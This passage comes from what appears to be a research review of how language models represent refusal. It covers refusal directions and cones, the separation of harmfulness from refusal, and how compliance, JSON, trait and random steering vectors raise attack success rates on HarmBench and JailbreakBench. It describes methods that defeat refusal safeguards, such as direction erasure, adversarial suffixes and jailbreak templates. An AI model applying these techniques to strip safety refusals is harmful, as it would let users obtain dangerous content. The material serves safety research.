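The directions also produced different kinds of refusal. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, every refusal they classified cited Gemma's nature or limits as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the answers said the request was unclear. The differences were weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason for refusal under nine of the eleven directions.

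### How several directions can work one control

A toy model shows how these results can be consistent. Suppose a model represents each token with three numbers and refuses whenever the first is above 1. The second makes it cite ethics when it refuses, and the third makes it cite its own limits. Let the direction for safety refusals be a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the direction for inability refusals be b = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they are clearly distinct.

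Adding 3a to (0, 0, 0) gives (1.8, 2.4, 0), and adding 3b gives (1.8, 0, 2.4). The model refuses in both cases but gives different reasons. Steering along either direction causes refusal because each raises the first number.

Erasure transfers less well. For example, a request that the model declines because of its limits has the activation (1.8, 0, 2.4). Erasing the safety direction a, whose dot product with this activation is 1.08, gives (1.15, −0.86, 2.4), rounded to two decimals. The first number is still above 1, so the model still refuses. Erasing the shared component (1, 0, 0) would stop both kinds of refusal. The directions can therefore be different vectors and still overlap in the part that decides whether the model refuses.

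On Gemma, none of the eleven directions removed more than 14.1% of refusals across all the sets, and even the directions from safety sets removed few refusals of safety requests. The toy model doesn't predict this. A likely explanation is that some of these directions were poor estimates for erasure, which would agree with Wollschläger and colleagues' earlier finding that many candidate directions are unusable. A failed erasure can therefore result from either a badly estimated direction or a separate refusal mechanism.

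Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into features people can often label. For each set, they identified the features active more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Steering with a small group of these features also raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, while random groups of features had a much weaker and less consistent effect. The selected features could also reconstruct the original directions closely, with average similarities from 0.85 to 0.97. This supports the idea that the directions are different mixtures of many of the same features.

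The size of the shared part is less certain. The researchers listed the top 1,000 features for each set and report that about 880 appear in all eleven lists. This contradicts their own pairwise comparisons, in which some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features, depending on the layer. The features common to all eleven cannot outnumber those common to any two. Lists this long may also include many features that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones, which would inflate the overlap.

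The feature labels are also imprecise. A language model named the features from the requests that activated them most, and the labels depended on which set of requests it was given. It labelled one feature as harmful public messaging when given requests from all the benchmarks, and as requests for unsupported media when given only requests beyond the model's abilities.

Most of these results are compatible with the one-direction account if it means that a single underlying quantity controls refusal, since many vectors may change that same quantity. The version in which only one vector works is untenable because the search for other vectors found some that also work.

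### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched numerically for directions that pass two tests of whether they control refusal. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They then asked whether whole regions of activation space would pass the same tests.

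The regions they looked for are cones. In two dimensions, a cone consists of every direction

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular directions of length one, and λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers that are zero or positive but not both zero. If b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0), which would require a negative λ₂. The restriction makes sense because a negative amount of b₂ would push against refusal while b₁ pushed towards it. Cones of three or more dimensions follow the same rule with more basis directions.

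The researchers trained cones of increasing dimension on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, drew 256 directions from each cone and erased each direction separately. They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model. A cone contains infinitely many directions, so this evidence suggests that refusal is not controlled by a single direction.

As the cones gained dimensions, more of the sampled directions had low attack success rates, and success rates fell more steeply in smaller models. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model represents each token with 5,120 numbers, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model uses 1,536. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that the extra room lets larger models hold more distinct refusal directions. They report cones of up to five dimensions, and some of the directions in the five-dimensional cones are weak.

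A cone of refusal directions does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model's activation at each token is two numbers, the model refuses when their sum is above 1.5, and a harmful request has the activation (1, 1). Erasing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), whose sum is 1, so the model complies. It also complies after erasing (0, 1), which leaves (1, 0), or (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.16, −0.12). Erasing any direction between the two axes stops the refusal, although refusal depends only on the sum.

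One experiment suggests that the directions in a real cone do more than change a single sum. For each request, the researchers tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone on Gemma 2 2B and kept the most successful result. With few attempts, this worked better than using one direction the same number of times with random variation in the wording. Different directions apparently succeeded on different requests. The advantage faded with more attempts, because random variation alone was enough.

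### Directions that are really independent

One might check whether two directions are perpendicular to test whether they involve separate mechanisms. Erasing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers can still mix them.

Suppose the activation is (2, 3), and the two directions are p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1). Erasing p gives (0, 3), which leaves the amount along q at 3. If the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, it turns the original activation into (2, 4) but leaves the erased one at (0, 3). Erasing p has therefore reduced the amount along q after that layer from 4 to 3, even though p and q are perpendicular. If the layer had processed each number separately, erasing p would not have changed the amount along q.

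Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions representationally independent if erasing either one doesn't change how strongly the other is expressed in the model's activations at any layer they examine. They measure the strength of expression by the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction. This test is stricter than checking the angle between the two directions because it includes the erasure's effects on later layers.

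The researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference-in-means direction, but the two failed the independence test because erasing either one weakened the other in later layers. They then searched for directions that control refusal and also pass the test, and found several in each model. Each was clearly more effective than a random direction, though success rates fell as the search went on. Each new direction had to be independent of all the earlier ones, which makes the search harder, and a model may also have only a few such directions.

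On Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional independent direction erased, and erasing four of these directions together worked better than erasing the ordinary refusal direction alone. But erasing several ordinary directions computed at different layers brought no improvement. This is the paper's best evidence that refusal has several partly separate components, since directions that all acted on one quantity should add little to one another. It also suggests that the difference in means may be so effective because it combines several weaker components in one vector.

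A numerical search can find directions that the model would never use in practice. To check for this, the researchers trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and made the model comply with 36% of harmful requests. Text can therefore suppress that direction, although this doesn't show that ordinary jailbreak prompts do. All the searches also used the same target answers, so the directions may be less distinct than if the target answers had differed.

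Other 2026 work suggests that refusal has backup mechanisms. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues, who found refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. If such features are common, refusals that survive erasure could come from components that are inactive in the intact model.

### What additional safety training adds

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3 model further safety training on jailbreak prompts and examined how its activations changed, whereas the studies discussed so far examined finished models. The training reduced the average harmfulness score of the model's answers to those prompts from 0.65 to 0.05.

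The researchers summarised the change at each layer as a linear transformation, then split it into perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the change each one explained. The direction that explained the most predicted whether the model would refuse, and erasing it eliminated the trained model's ability to refuse. So far this resembles what Arditi and colleagues found.

The smaller directions responded more to the form of jailbreak prompts than to their harmfulness. One responded to words that set up a hypothetical scene, and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing prompts. Another direction responded to an imaginary scenario combined with a scripted cheerful opening. When Pan and colleagues removed it, the model could no longer refuse one family of jailbreak prompts with that pattern but still refused the other families. Removing most of the smaller directions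 while leaving the largest in place also reduced refusal, because the smaller ones affect how strongly the largest activates.

In this picture, several directions respond to different warning signs and feed into a dominant one that determines whether the model refuses. This also fits the finding that perpendicular directions can affect each other. Pan and colleagues' method always produces perpendicular directions, so the angle between them doesn't show that they are separate mechanisms. The selective loss of one kind of refusal is much better evidence of that.

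A model that relies on warning signs to refuse can miss attacks that lack them. After the model had trained on 80 examples of each type of attack, jailbreak prompts rewritten to avoid the words that triggered refusal still succeeded 42% of the time, while the other attacks succeeded at most 12% of the time. Pan and colleagues suggest that the training had partly taught the model to recognize superficial features of known jailbreaks.

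The experiment captures only what one extra round of training changed, so it may miss anything the model had already learned, including its earlier ability to recognise harmful content. The refusal a developer originally trains into a model could be organised differently.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The usual difference in means combines harmfulness with refusal. To separate them, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

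The researchers also compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the fixed markers that follow it. A chat model's input includes these markers to signal that the request is over and a reply should begin. Attention lets the model use the whole request at both positions.

In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by harmfulness. Activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. At the last marker, they instead resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. The models thus seem to encode harmfulness by the end of the request and determine whether to refuse slightly later.

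Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. On Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

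Since both directions can cause refusal, the researchers needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that began to classify a harmless request as harmful should change its answer from "No" to "Certainly", which is the opposite of a refusal.

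When the model was asked whether a request was harmful, steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly" for harmless requests, and steering against it changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No" for harmful ones. Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests or subtracting it from harmful ones generally left the answer unchanged. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request, whereas the refusal direction mostly acts on the response.

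The evidence about the harmfulness direction is strong, because it pushed the model towards an agreeable word when the answer would otherwise have been "No". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. If that direction simply makes words like "No" more likely, the answer would stay "No" whether or not the direction also changed the model's assessment. Subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly" even for harmless requests, which suggests that it directly affects word choice. The test therefore cannot rule out a smaller effect on the assessment.

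Results from Joad and colleagues also suggest that the ordinary refusal direction doesn't represent refusal alone. They computed a direction by comparing harmless requests that Gemma refused with harmless requests that it answered, so that harmfulness stayed roughly constant and only refusal varied. Its cosine similarity with the ordinary direction was about 0.10. When they compared refused and answered harmful requests, the similarity was 0.47. Both figures should have been much higher if the ordinary direction represented only refusal.

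This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests resemble refused harmful ones just before the reply. The studies used different models and different measures of resemblance, and the direction computed from refused harmless requests was less stable than the others. It is also possible that models refuse harmless requests through a partly different process.

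### Complying while still registering harm

Some researchers had assumed that erasing the refusal direction makes a model treat a harmful request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues used fine-tuning to test whether a model can comply with a request while still representing it as harmful. They trained models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, until the models also complied with harmful requests that were not in the training data. The harmfulness signal at the end of those requests hardly changed, however many examples the researchers used. They report similar results for the refusal representation, so the fine-tuning may have mainly changed how the models used both signals.

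Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally weakened the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal remained strong. Persuasive prompts sometimes made the model represent a harmful request as harmless. A jailbreak can therefore succeed by changing how the model represents the request or by stopping a representation of harm from leading to refusal.

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to classify plainly worded harmful requests that models had accepted. It correctly identified 93.9% of them as harmful on Llama 2, but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. Llama 3 and Qwen2 apparently accepted a large minority of these requests because they did not represent them as harmful.

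Fine-tuning is also a different intervention from erasure. The low similarity between the refusal and harmfulness directions on Llama 2 suggests that erasing the first would remove very little of the second. At a cosine similarity of 0.1, the harmfulness direction would keep more than 99% of its length. But the independence experiments show that erasing one direction can weaken another in later layers, so erasing refusal could still weaken the harmfulness signal there. GPT-OSS-20B still mentioned legal concerns in its reasoning after erasure, before it complied, which is more direct evidence that some recognition of harm can survive. A proper test would measure the harmfulness signal in the same model before and after erasure.

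## How steering for other purposes weakens refusal

Erasing a refusal direction is meant to remove refusal, but developers also steer models for ordinary reasons, such as getting them to answer more readily or keep to a format. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that such steering can also make models comply with harmful requests. The studies tend to call it "benign", but they use the word in different senses.

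### Three senses of "benign"

A steering vector can be benign in its data, its purpose or the concept it represents. The data is benign if nobody used harmful requests or answers to compute the vector. The purpose is benign if a developer adds the vector to make a product more useful. The concept is benign if it has no evident connection with safety.

A developer might take a hundred cooking questions, pair each with a helpful answer and with a refusal, and compute the difference in activations. The resulting vector represents refusal, even though the data are harmless and the purpose may be too. If subtracting it makes the model answer harmful requests, the model probably refuses cooking questions and dangerous questions in much the same way. The same effect from a vector for a file format would be more surprising, and more worrying because a developer would have no reason to suspect it.

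Xiong and colleagues tested both kinds of vector, one for compliance and one for JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* covers traits and attitudes such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, followed up that work with a different judge model. Korznikov and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features and random directions.

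| Study | Vector | Data behind it | Useful purpose | Connection with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Compliance | Harmless instructions | Yes | Direct |
| Goyal and Daumé | Less over-refusal | Harmless requests, some of which sound harmful | Yes | Direct |
| Xiong and colleagues | JSON format | Questions with and without a formatting instruction | Yes | None evident |
| *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*; Li and Kasneci | Traits and attitudes | Multiple-choice questions | For some traits | Close for some traits |
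| Korznikov and colleagues | Labelled features | No chosen examples | For some features | None evident from many labels |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Random directions | None | No | None |

### Steering towards compliance

Xiong and colleagues computed their compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and with a helpful reply. The direction that separates the two kinds of reply represents refusal, so they reversed its sign. Adding the reversed vector is almost the same as subtracting a refusal vector, and Panickssery and colleagues had already found that this subtraction makes refusing answers less likely.

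They then gave three models the harmful requests in HarmBench, both as written and as rewritten by an automated attack. These are the attack success rates:

| Model and condition | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, as written | 0% | 16% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, as written | 2% | 38.5% | 20% |
| Gemma 7B, as written | 3.25% | 25.5% | 15.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, automated attack | 77% | 94.25% | 88.75% |
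| Llama 3 8B, automated attack | 71% | 81.25% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 7B, automated attack | 71% | 93.5% | 90.25% |

Without any jailbreak prompt, the compliance vector raised the number of harmful answers from Llama 3 8B from 8 to 154. The automated attack already succeeded on most requests, so its success rates had less room to rise. On Llama 2 7B, however, its success rate rose from 77% to about 94%. The paper's main text gives this last figure as 95%, and its introduction and conclusion mention rates of up to 99%, but the highest rate in its tables is 94.25%.

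Two other automated attacks also worked better on Llama 2 7B with the compliance vector. One attack's success rate rose from 10% to 20%, and the other's rose from 20% to 34%. Xiong and colleagues tried them on only 50 requests, so these increases amount to five and seven requests.

The benefits on harmless requests were mostly small. Of 100 such requests, Llama 2 7B refused 9 before steering and 6 after, and Llama 3 8B refused 2 before and none after. Only Gemma 7B, which refused 18 before steering, had much over-refusal to correct. A developer who knew how the vector affected harmful requests would probably not add it to either Llama model for such small gains, but one who tested only harmless requests would see just the improvement.

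The way the researchers chose the steering strength may have inflated the results. They tuned it on Llama 3 8B to keep answer quality high and the refusal rate low, but they measured refusals on harmful questions. A developer who only wanted the model to refuse fewer harmless requests would not favour a setting because it made the model answer harmful ones. Tuning on harmless requests alone might have led to a weaker setting and a figure below 38.5%.

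### Correcting over-refusal

A compliance vector computed from ordinary instructions can't separate mistaken refusals from justified ones. Goyal and Daumé studied whether more careful methods can remove only the mistaken ones in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They targeted refusals of requests that sound harmful but aren't, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

They call steering specific if it changes only the property it is meant to change, and they divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, which here is refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it keeps that related behaviour under different conditions, which here means when a jailbreak prompt precedes the harmful request. For each part they compute

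Δ = m(M′) − m(M)

where M is the original model, M′ is the steered model and m is a measurement such as the refusal rate.

Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests before steering and 97 after. Its control specificity is nearly perfect, with a Δ of −1. When jailbreak prompts are added to the requests, the same model might refuse 80 before steering and 50 after, a Δ of −30. A developer who tested only plainly worded requests would conclude that the vector was safe.

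Goyal and Daumé compared five ways of computing a steering vector. All five reduced over-refusal while largely preserving general abilities and the refusal of plainly worded harmful requests, but steering consistently made the models much more vulnerable to jailbreak prompts. Even methods designed to protect justified refusals had this effect, including one that makes the steering vector perpendicular to a direction for those refusals. That method's result is less surprising given Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that changing one of two perpendicular directions can affect the other in later layers.

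Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector, by contrast, also weakened refusal of plainly worded harmful requests. The difference may come from the data, because Goyal and Daumé's examples include harmless requests that a model is inclined to mistake for harmful ones, while Xiong and colleagues used ordinary instructions. The studies also used different models and steering strengths, so the comparison can't confirm that the data is responsible.

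Goyal and Daumé found a similar loss of robustness in a task unrelated to refusal. They steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steering worked, and the models still answered correctly when they had no text to rely on. But they became more vulnerable to irrelevant or misleading passages. Whatever its target, steering that works well in the conditions it was designed for can apparently make models less robust in others.

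Developers could easily have overlooked this. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found no tests of robust specificity. Most evaluations covered only fluency or general performance, and some covered neither.

### A vector for a file format

The JSON vector is a cleaner test of accidental damage because it doesn't reverse a refusal vector. Xiong and colleagues computed it by averaging the difference in activations between 400 questions with an instruction to answer in JSON and the same questions without it. As intended, the vector raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 61% to 74% on Llama 2 7B, from 63% to 69% on Llama 3 8B and from 69% to 81% on Gemma 7B.

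Steering with the JSON vector also increased the attack success rate on HarmBench in all three models. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to none of the 400 requests before steering and to 46 with the vector. Without a jailbreak prompt, the increases were between 11.5 and 18 percentage points, smaller than with the compliance vector but too large to be due to chance.

The evidence from SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, is weaker. Xiong and colleagues used two classifiers to detect refusals. The JSON vector reduced refusals by 2 to 15 points, depending on the model, according to one classifier, but by only 3 to 5 points according to the other. Differences that small could be due to chance if the test used 100 questions, as the researchers' tuning experiment did.

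The JSON vector may also weaken refusal by changing how the model begins its answer. These models usually refuse in prose, often beginning with an apology, whereas a JSON answer begins with a bracket. Steering towards a bracket could make the usual opening of a refusal less likely, even though file formats have nothing to do with harm. A vector for a personality trait would not have this effect unless the trait also changed how the model begins an answer.

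### Traits and attitudes

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* examines nine traits and attitudes, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness, a survival instinct, a preference for short-term rewards, opposition to LGBTQ rights and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. The researchers computed each vector from multiple-choice questions by contrasting an answer that expressed the trait with one that did not. They chose traits with no explicit link to refusal, although sycophancy is close to compliance.

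They steered Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both as written and in two fixed jailbreak templates. One template dictated how the answer should begin, and the other forbade refusal language.

Depending on the vector, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The extremes give an exaggerated impression of the usual effect. Without a jailbreak template the change was typically below 15 points, and the averages are lower still. The next table shows the average size of the change in percentage points, over all traits and strengths and regardless of whether the rate went up or down:

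| Model | As written | Dictated opening | Forbidden refusal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Steering changed the outcome of only a few in every hundred requests when they were used as written. It had a large effect on the three bigger Qwen models under the templates, and a modest effect on the others. The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. The table only partly supports this, because the 32-billion-parameter model changed less than the 14-billion one under the dictated opening, and all the evidence about size comes from one model family.

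The paper's opening illustration doesn't fit this pattern. It shows Qwen 2.5 14B giving harmful answers to 4% of requests without steering and to 42% with only the self-awareness vector and no jailbreak template. This 38-point rise is more than eleven times the model's average change. An average over many traits and steering strengths can include one very large value, so the 42% is possible, but the paper doesn't explain it. Until someone reproduces it, it is a poor guide to what trait vectors do without a jailbreak prompt.

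The direction of the change was often hard to guess from the trait. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to jailbreak. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so they had become more likely to refuse in general.

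Reversing the sign of a vector roughly reversed its effect. Developers often subtract a vector to reduce a trait, and this can strengthen or weaken refusal even when their intentions are good. Subtracting the sycophancy vector should make a model somewhat harder to jailbreak, but subtracting the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, in order to reduce bias, would probably make it easier to jailbreak.

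Li and Kasneci found that steering raised attack success rates in tests with newer vectors and a different judge model. Their main aim was to repair steering vectors, but they first measured the damage on three models, using vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction). They tested harmful requests as written and under six kinds of attack. Steering raised the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 35.0% on Qwen 2.5 7B, from 9.0% to 26.8% on Qwen 2.5 14B and from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. In the worst case on the Llama model, the rate rose from 4.7% to 51.2%.

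These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical trait vector, because Li and Kasneci chose the three traits that were easiest to steer. A vector that barely changes its target behaviour may also weaken refusal less. But developers are unlikely to deploy vectors that don't work, so the effective ones are the more relevant sample.

Steering can also change behaviours other than refusal. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. They found that side effects were common and often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour could change another even when the reverse effect was small. A developer who finds that steering towards refusal doesn't affect their target behaviour therefore can't conclude that steering towards the target won't weaken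 refusal.

### Labelled features and random directions

The vectors discussed so far all represent something that a person chose. Korznikov and colleagues instead steered along random directions, using models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon families with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. No developer would steer this way on purpose, but the experiment shows how much a vector can weaken refusal even when it has no meaningful connection to refusal.

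Before steering, the models complied with none of the harmful requests. The revised version of the paper reports that they complied with 1–13% under random steering, depending on the model and conditions, although it also reports 18% in one setting. The first version, from 2025, reported 2–27%. The 27% matches the result for malware and hacking requests on Llama 3 8B, where the average across all kinds of request was 17%.

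The researchers also tested 1,000 sparse autoencoder features on Llama 3.1 8B, using the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. In the revised version, 4.6% of the resulting answers were harmful. With 817 of the features, the model gave a harmful answer to at least one request, but the strongest feature produced harmful answers to only 35.

The revised version gives two different counts of the features that broke five or more requests, 353 in the text and 668 in a figure caption. The first version gave 668 in both places, so the caption was probably never updated.

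The first version reported that labelled features were more dangerous than random directions, with compliance rates 2 to 4 points higher under the same conditions. The revised abstract describes their harmful potential only as "comparable". In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, 387 of 1,000 random directions broke refusal on five or more requests, compared with 353 features. The settings differed, so the comparison is not strict, but it gives no reason to think the features' meanings contributed to the harm.

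Many of the most harmful features had innocent labels, such as branding or physical position. If random directions do about as much damage, the labels are irrelevant to the harm, and these results don't show that the model associates branding with crime. But a developer still can't use the labels to tell which features are safe.

Testing each feature is difficult too, because different features broke different requests. A feature that broke a request in one category was not much more likely than other features to break requests in another. Suppose a feature breaks 5 of the 100 requests. A developer who tests it on ten of the 100, chosen at random, has a 58% chance of seeing no harmful answer. An attacker who can send many requests is more likely to find the five that work.

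Korznikov and colleagues also found that weak vectors can be combined into a stronger one that works on requests it was not built from.

The researchers' test through a public steering interface is better evidence about ordinary use because they kept the provider's default strength. They steered with a feature about branding and obtained harmful answers to several requests. The model presented some of these answers as fiction but still gave the harmful content. However, the researchers had picked a feature they already knew to be harmful, and they showed only a handful of answers. The test therefore shows that steering at the default strength can break refusal, but not how often this would happen with a feature a customer chose for another reason.

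### Older models and newer ones

Xiong and colleagues also tested the compliance vector with 50 HarmBench requests on a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, and on a modified version of Llama 3 8B. For the requests as written, steering raised the number of harmful answers from zero to three in GPT-OSS-20B and from zero to one in the modified Llama model.

Steering made a larger difference under the automated attack, whose success rate rose from 62% to 84% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 52% to 70% on the modified Llama model. Fifty requests are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern agrees with the findings of Goyal and Daumé and of the study of traits. A steered model may still refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests but be clearly easier to jailbreak. Xiong and colleagues could not run the JSON test on these models because the software they used for it didn't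 support them, so they tested the newer model only with the vector most closely related to refusal.

### How the judges affect the numbers

Xiong and colleagues used two classifiers to measure refusals on SorryBench, and the results for Llama 3 8B differed greatly between them. Steering with the compliance vector lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 25% to 11% according to one classifier, and from 86% to 30% according to the other.

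The classifier with the lower figures probably missed many refusals, since the same model gave harmful answers to only 2% of the HarmBench requests. The researchers also used this classifier to count refusals of harmless requests, so Llama 3 8B may have refused more than 2% of those before steering. If it did, the compliance vector was more useful than it appeared.

Korznikov and colleagues' judge has a different problem, which matters most when harmful answers are rare. Of the answers it called harmful, 6% were safe. If the same error applies to the 4.6% of answers judged harmful under feature steering, false alarms make up about 0.3% of all answers, which hardly affects the result. But if false alarms also make up about 0.3% of all answers from a model with a measured compliance rate of 1%, they would account for more than a quarter of that 1%. The lower end of the 1–13% range is therefore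 much less certain than the upper end. The researchers also checked the judge on only one model.

### When steering garbles the text

Korznikov and colleagues found that harmful answers became more common as they increased the strength of random steering, but only up to a point. Beyond that, more of the answers were incoherent, and the rate of harmful answers fell because their judge classified incoherent answers as safe. Their compliance rates therefore measure how often the model gave harmful help, and may understate how often it failed to refuse.

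*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* instead leaves incomprehensible answers out of the calculation. If 10 of a model's 100 answers are harmful and 20 are incomprehensible, this method gives a success rate of 10/80, or 12.5%, whereas counting the incomprehensible answers as safe gives 10%. The choice made little difference to that study, because fewer than 5% of the answers were incomprehensible in almost every test, which is too few to explain a rise of 57 points.

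The compliance vector doesn't seem to have garbled the text either. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the quality of answers to harmless requests, and the scores of all three steered models went up.

The study of traits offers weaker evidence that steering left the models' general abilities intact. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, Gemma 7B scored 22% with and without steering, which is worse than guessing. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 46.1% to 58.4% with one vector, an implausibly large gain from steering for a personality trait. On a test of factual recall, each of the four Qwen models scored exactly the same with every vector as with none. A test whose scores don't change may be insensitive to steering, so these results don't rule out some loss of ability.

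## Why unrelated steering vectors affect refusal

It is not obvious why a vector for JSON output would make a model answer harmful requests, and it is even less obvious why a random direction would. Researchers have offered three explanations. The vector may point partly against the refusal direction, so that steering reduces refusal along with having its intended effect. It may disrupt the model's computation in general, and refusal may be sensitive to that disruption. Or it may change the first few words of the answer, and the model then continues in keeping with them. More than one of these can be true, and the third explains when refusal fails more than why. But they lead to different predictions about what happens when someone reverses a vector or removes part of it.

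### How a small overlap can matter

Xiong and colleagues suggest a simplified picture in which a model refuses when a score passes a threshold. The score is how far a request's activation x extends along a direction r of length one. Steering with a vector v, also of length one, at strength α changes the score to

r·(x + αv) = r·x + α cos(v, r)

where cos(v, r) is the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

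Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 2, and a harmful request scores 3. The request's safety margin, its distance from the refusal threshold, is 1. Steering at strength 10 with a vector whose cosine similarity to r is −0.15 lowers the score by 1.5. The new score is 1.5, so the model answers, even though the vector is almost perpendicular to r (about 99 degrees).

This also explains why steering and jailbreak prompts work so well together. A vector with a cosine of −0.05 would lower the score from 3 to 2.5, and the model would still refuse. If a jailbreak prompt had already lowered the score to 2.4, the same vector would take it to 1.9, and the model would comply.

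### Overlap predicts the effect of trait vectors

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests whether a vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts how much it weakens refusal. For each of nine trait vectors in each model, the researchers computed the cosine similarity with the refusal direction and how fast the attack success rate rose as steering went from strongly reversed to strongly forward. They then fitted a straight line through each model's nine points. The line's R² is the share of the variation between vectors that it accounts for.

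The table gives R² for harmful requests as written and for the study's two jailbreak templates. The last column shows how much the average effect on attack success shrank when the researchers removed the overlapping part of each vector.

| Model | As written | Dictated opening | Forbidden refusal language | Effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 10.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 24.6% |
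| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 14.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 19.1% |

With a dictated opening, overlap with the refusal direction accounts for at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. Overlap also explains results that the traits' meanings did not. The sycophancy and self-awareness vectors, which made models easier to jailbreak, point against the refusal direction. The vectors for opposition to LGBTQ rights and coordination with other AI systems, which made models harder to jailbreak, point along it.

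Qwen 2.5 3B, an apparent exception, probably follows the same pattern as the other models. Under the dictated opening, steering changed its attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average, so there was almost no effect to predict. Under the other template, overlap predicted the effect on this model about as well as on the others.

The pattern is more reliable than the exact values of R². With nine points, an observed value of 0.87 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.97. The cosines also fall into two groups on either side of zero, and a straight line can fit two well-separated groups closely even if overlap predicts little within each group. The results for the six models are also not independent, because they use the same nine traits and four of the models belong to one family.

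The researchers also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, because the fitted line was steeper for larger Qwen models under both templates. On the 14-billion-parameter model with a dictated opening, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would raise the attack success rate by about 18 points more per unit of strength than a perpendicular vector. However, cosine similarity ignores length, and the method as they describe it leaves each vector at its original length, so larger models may have received longer vectors. The slope also shows no steady trend with size for requests as written.

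### Why removing the overlap repairs so little

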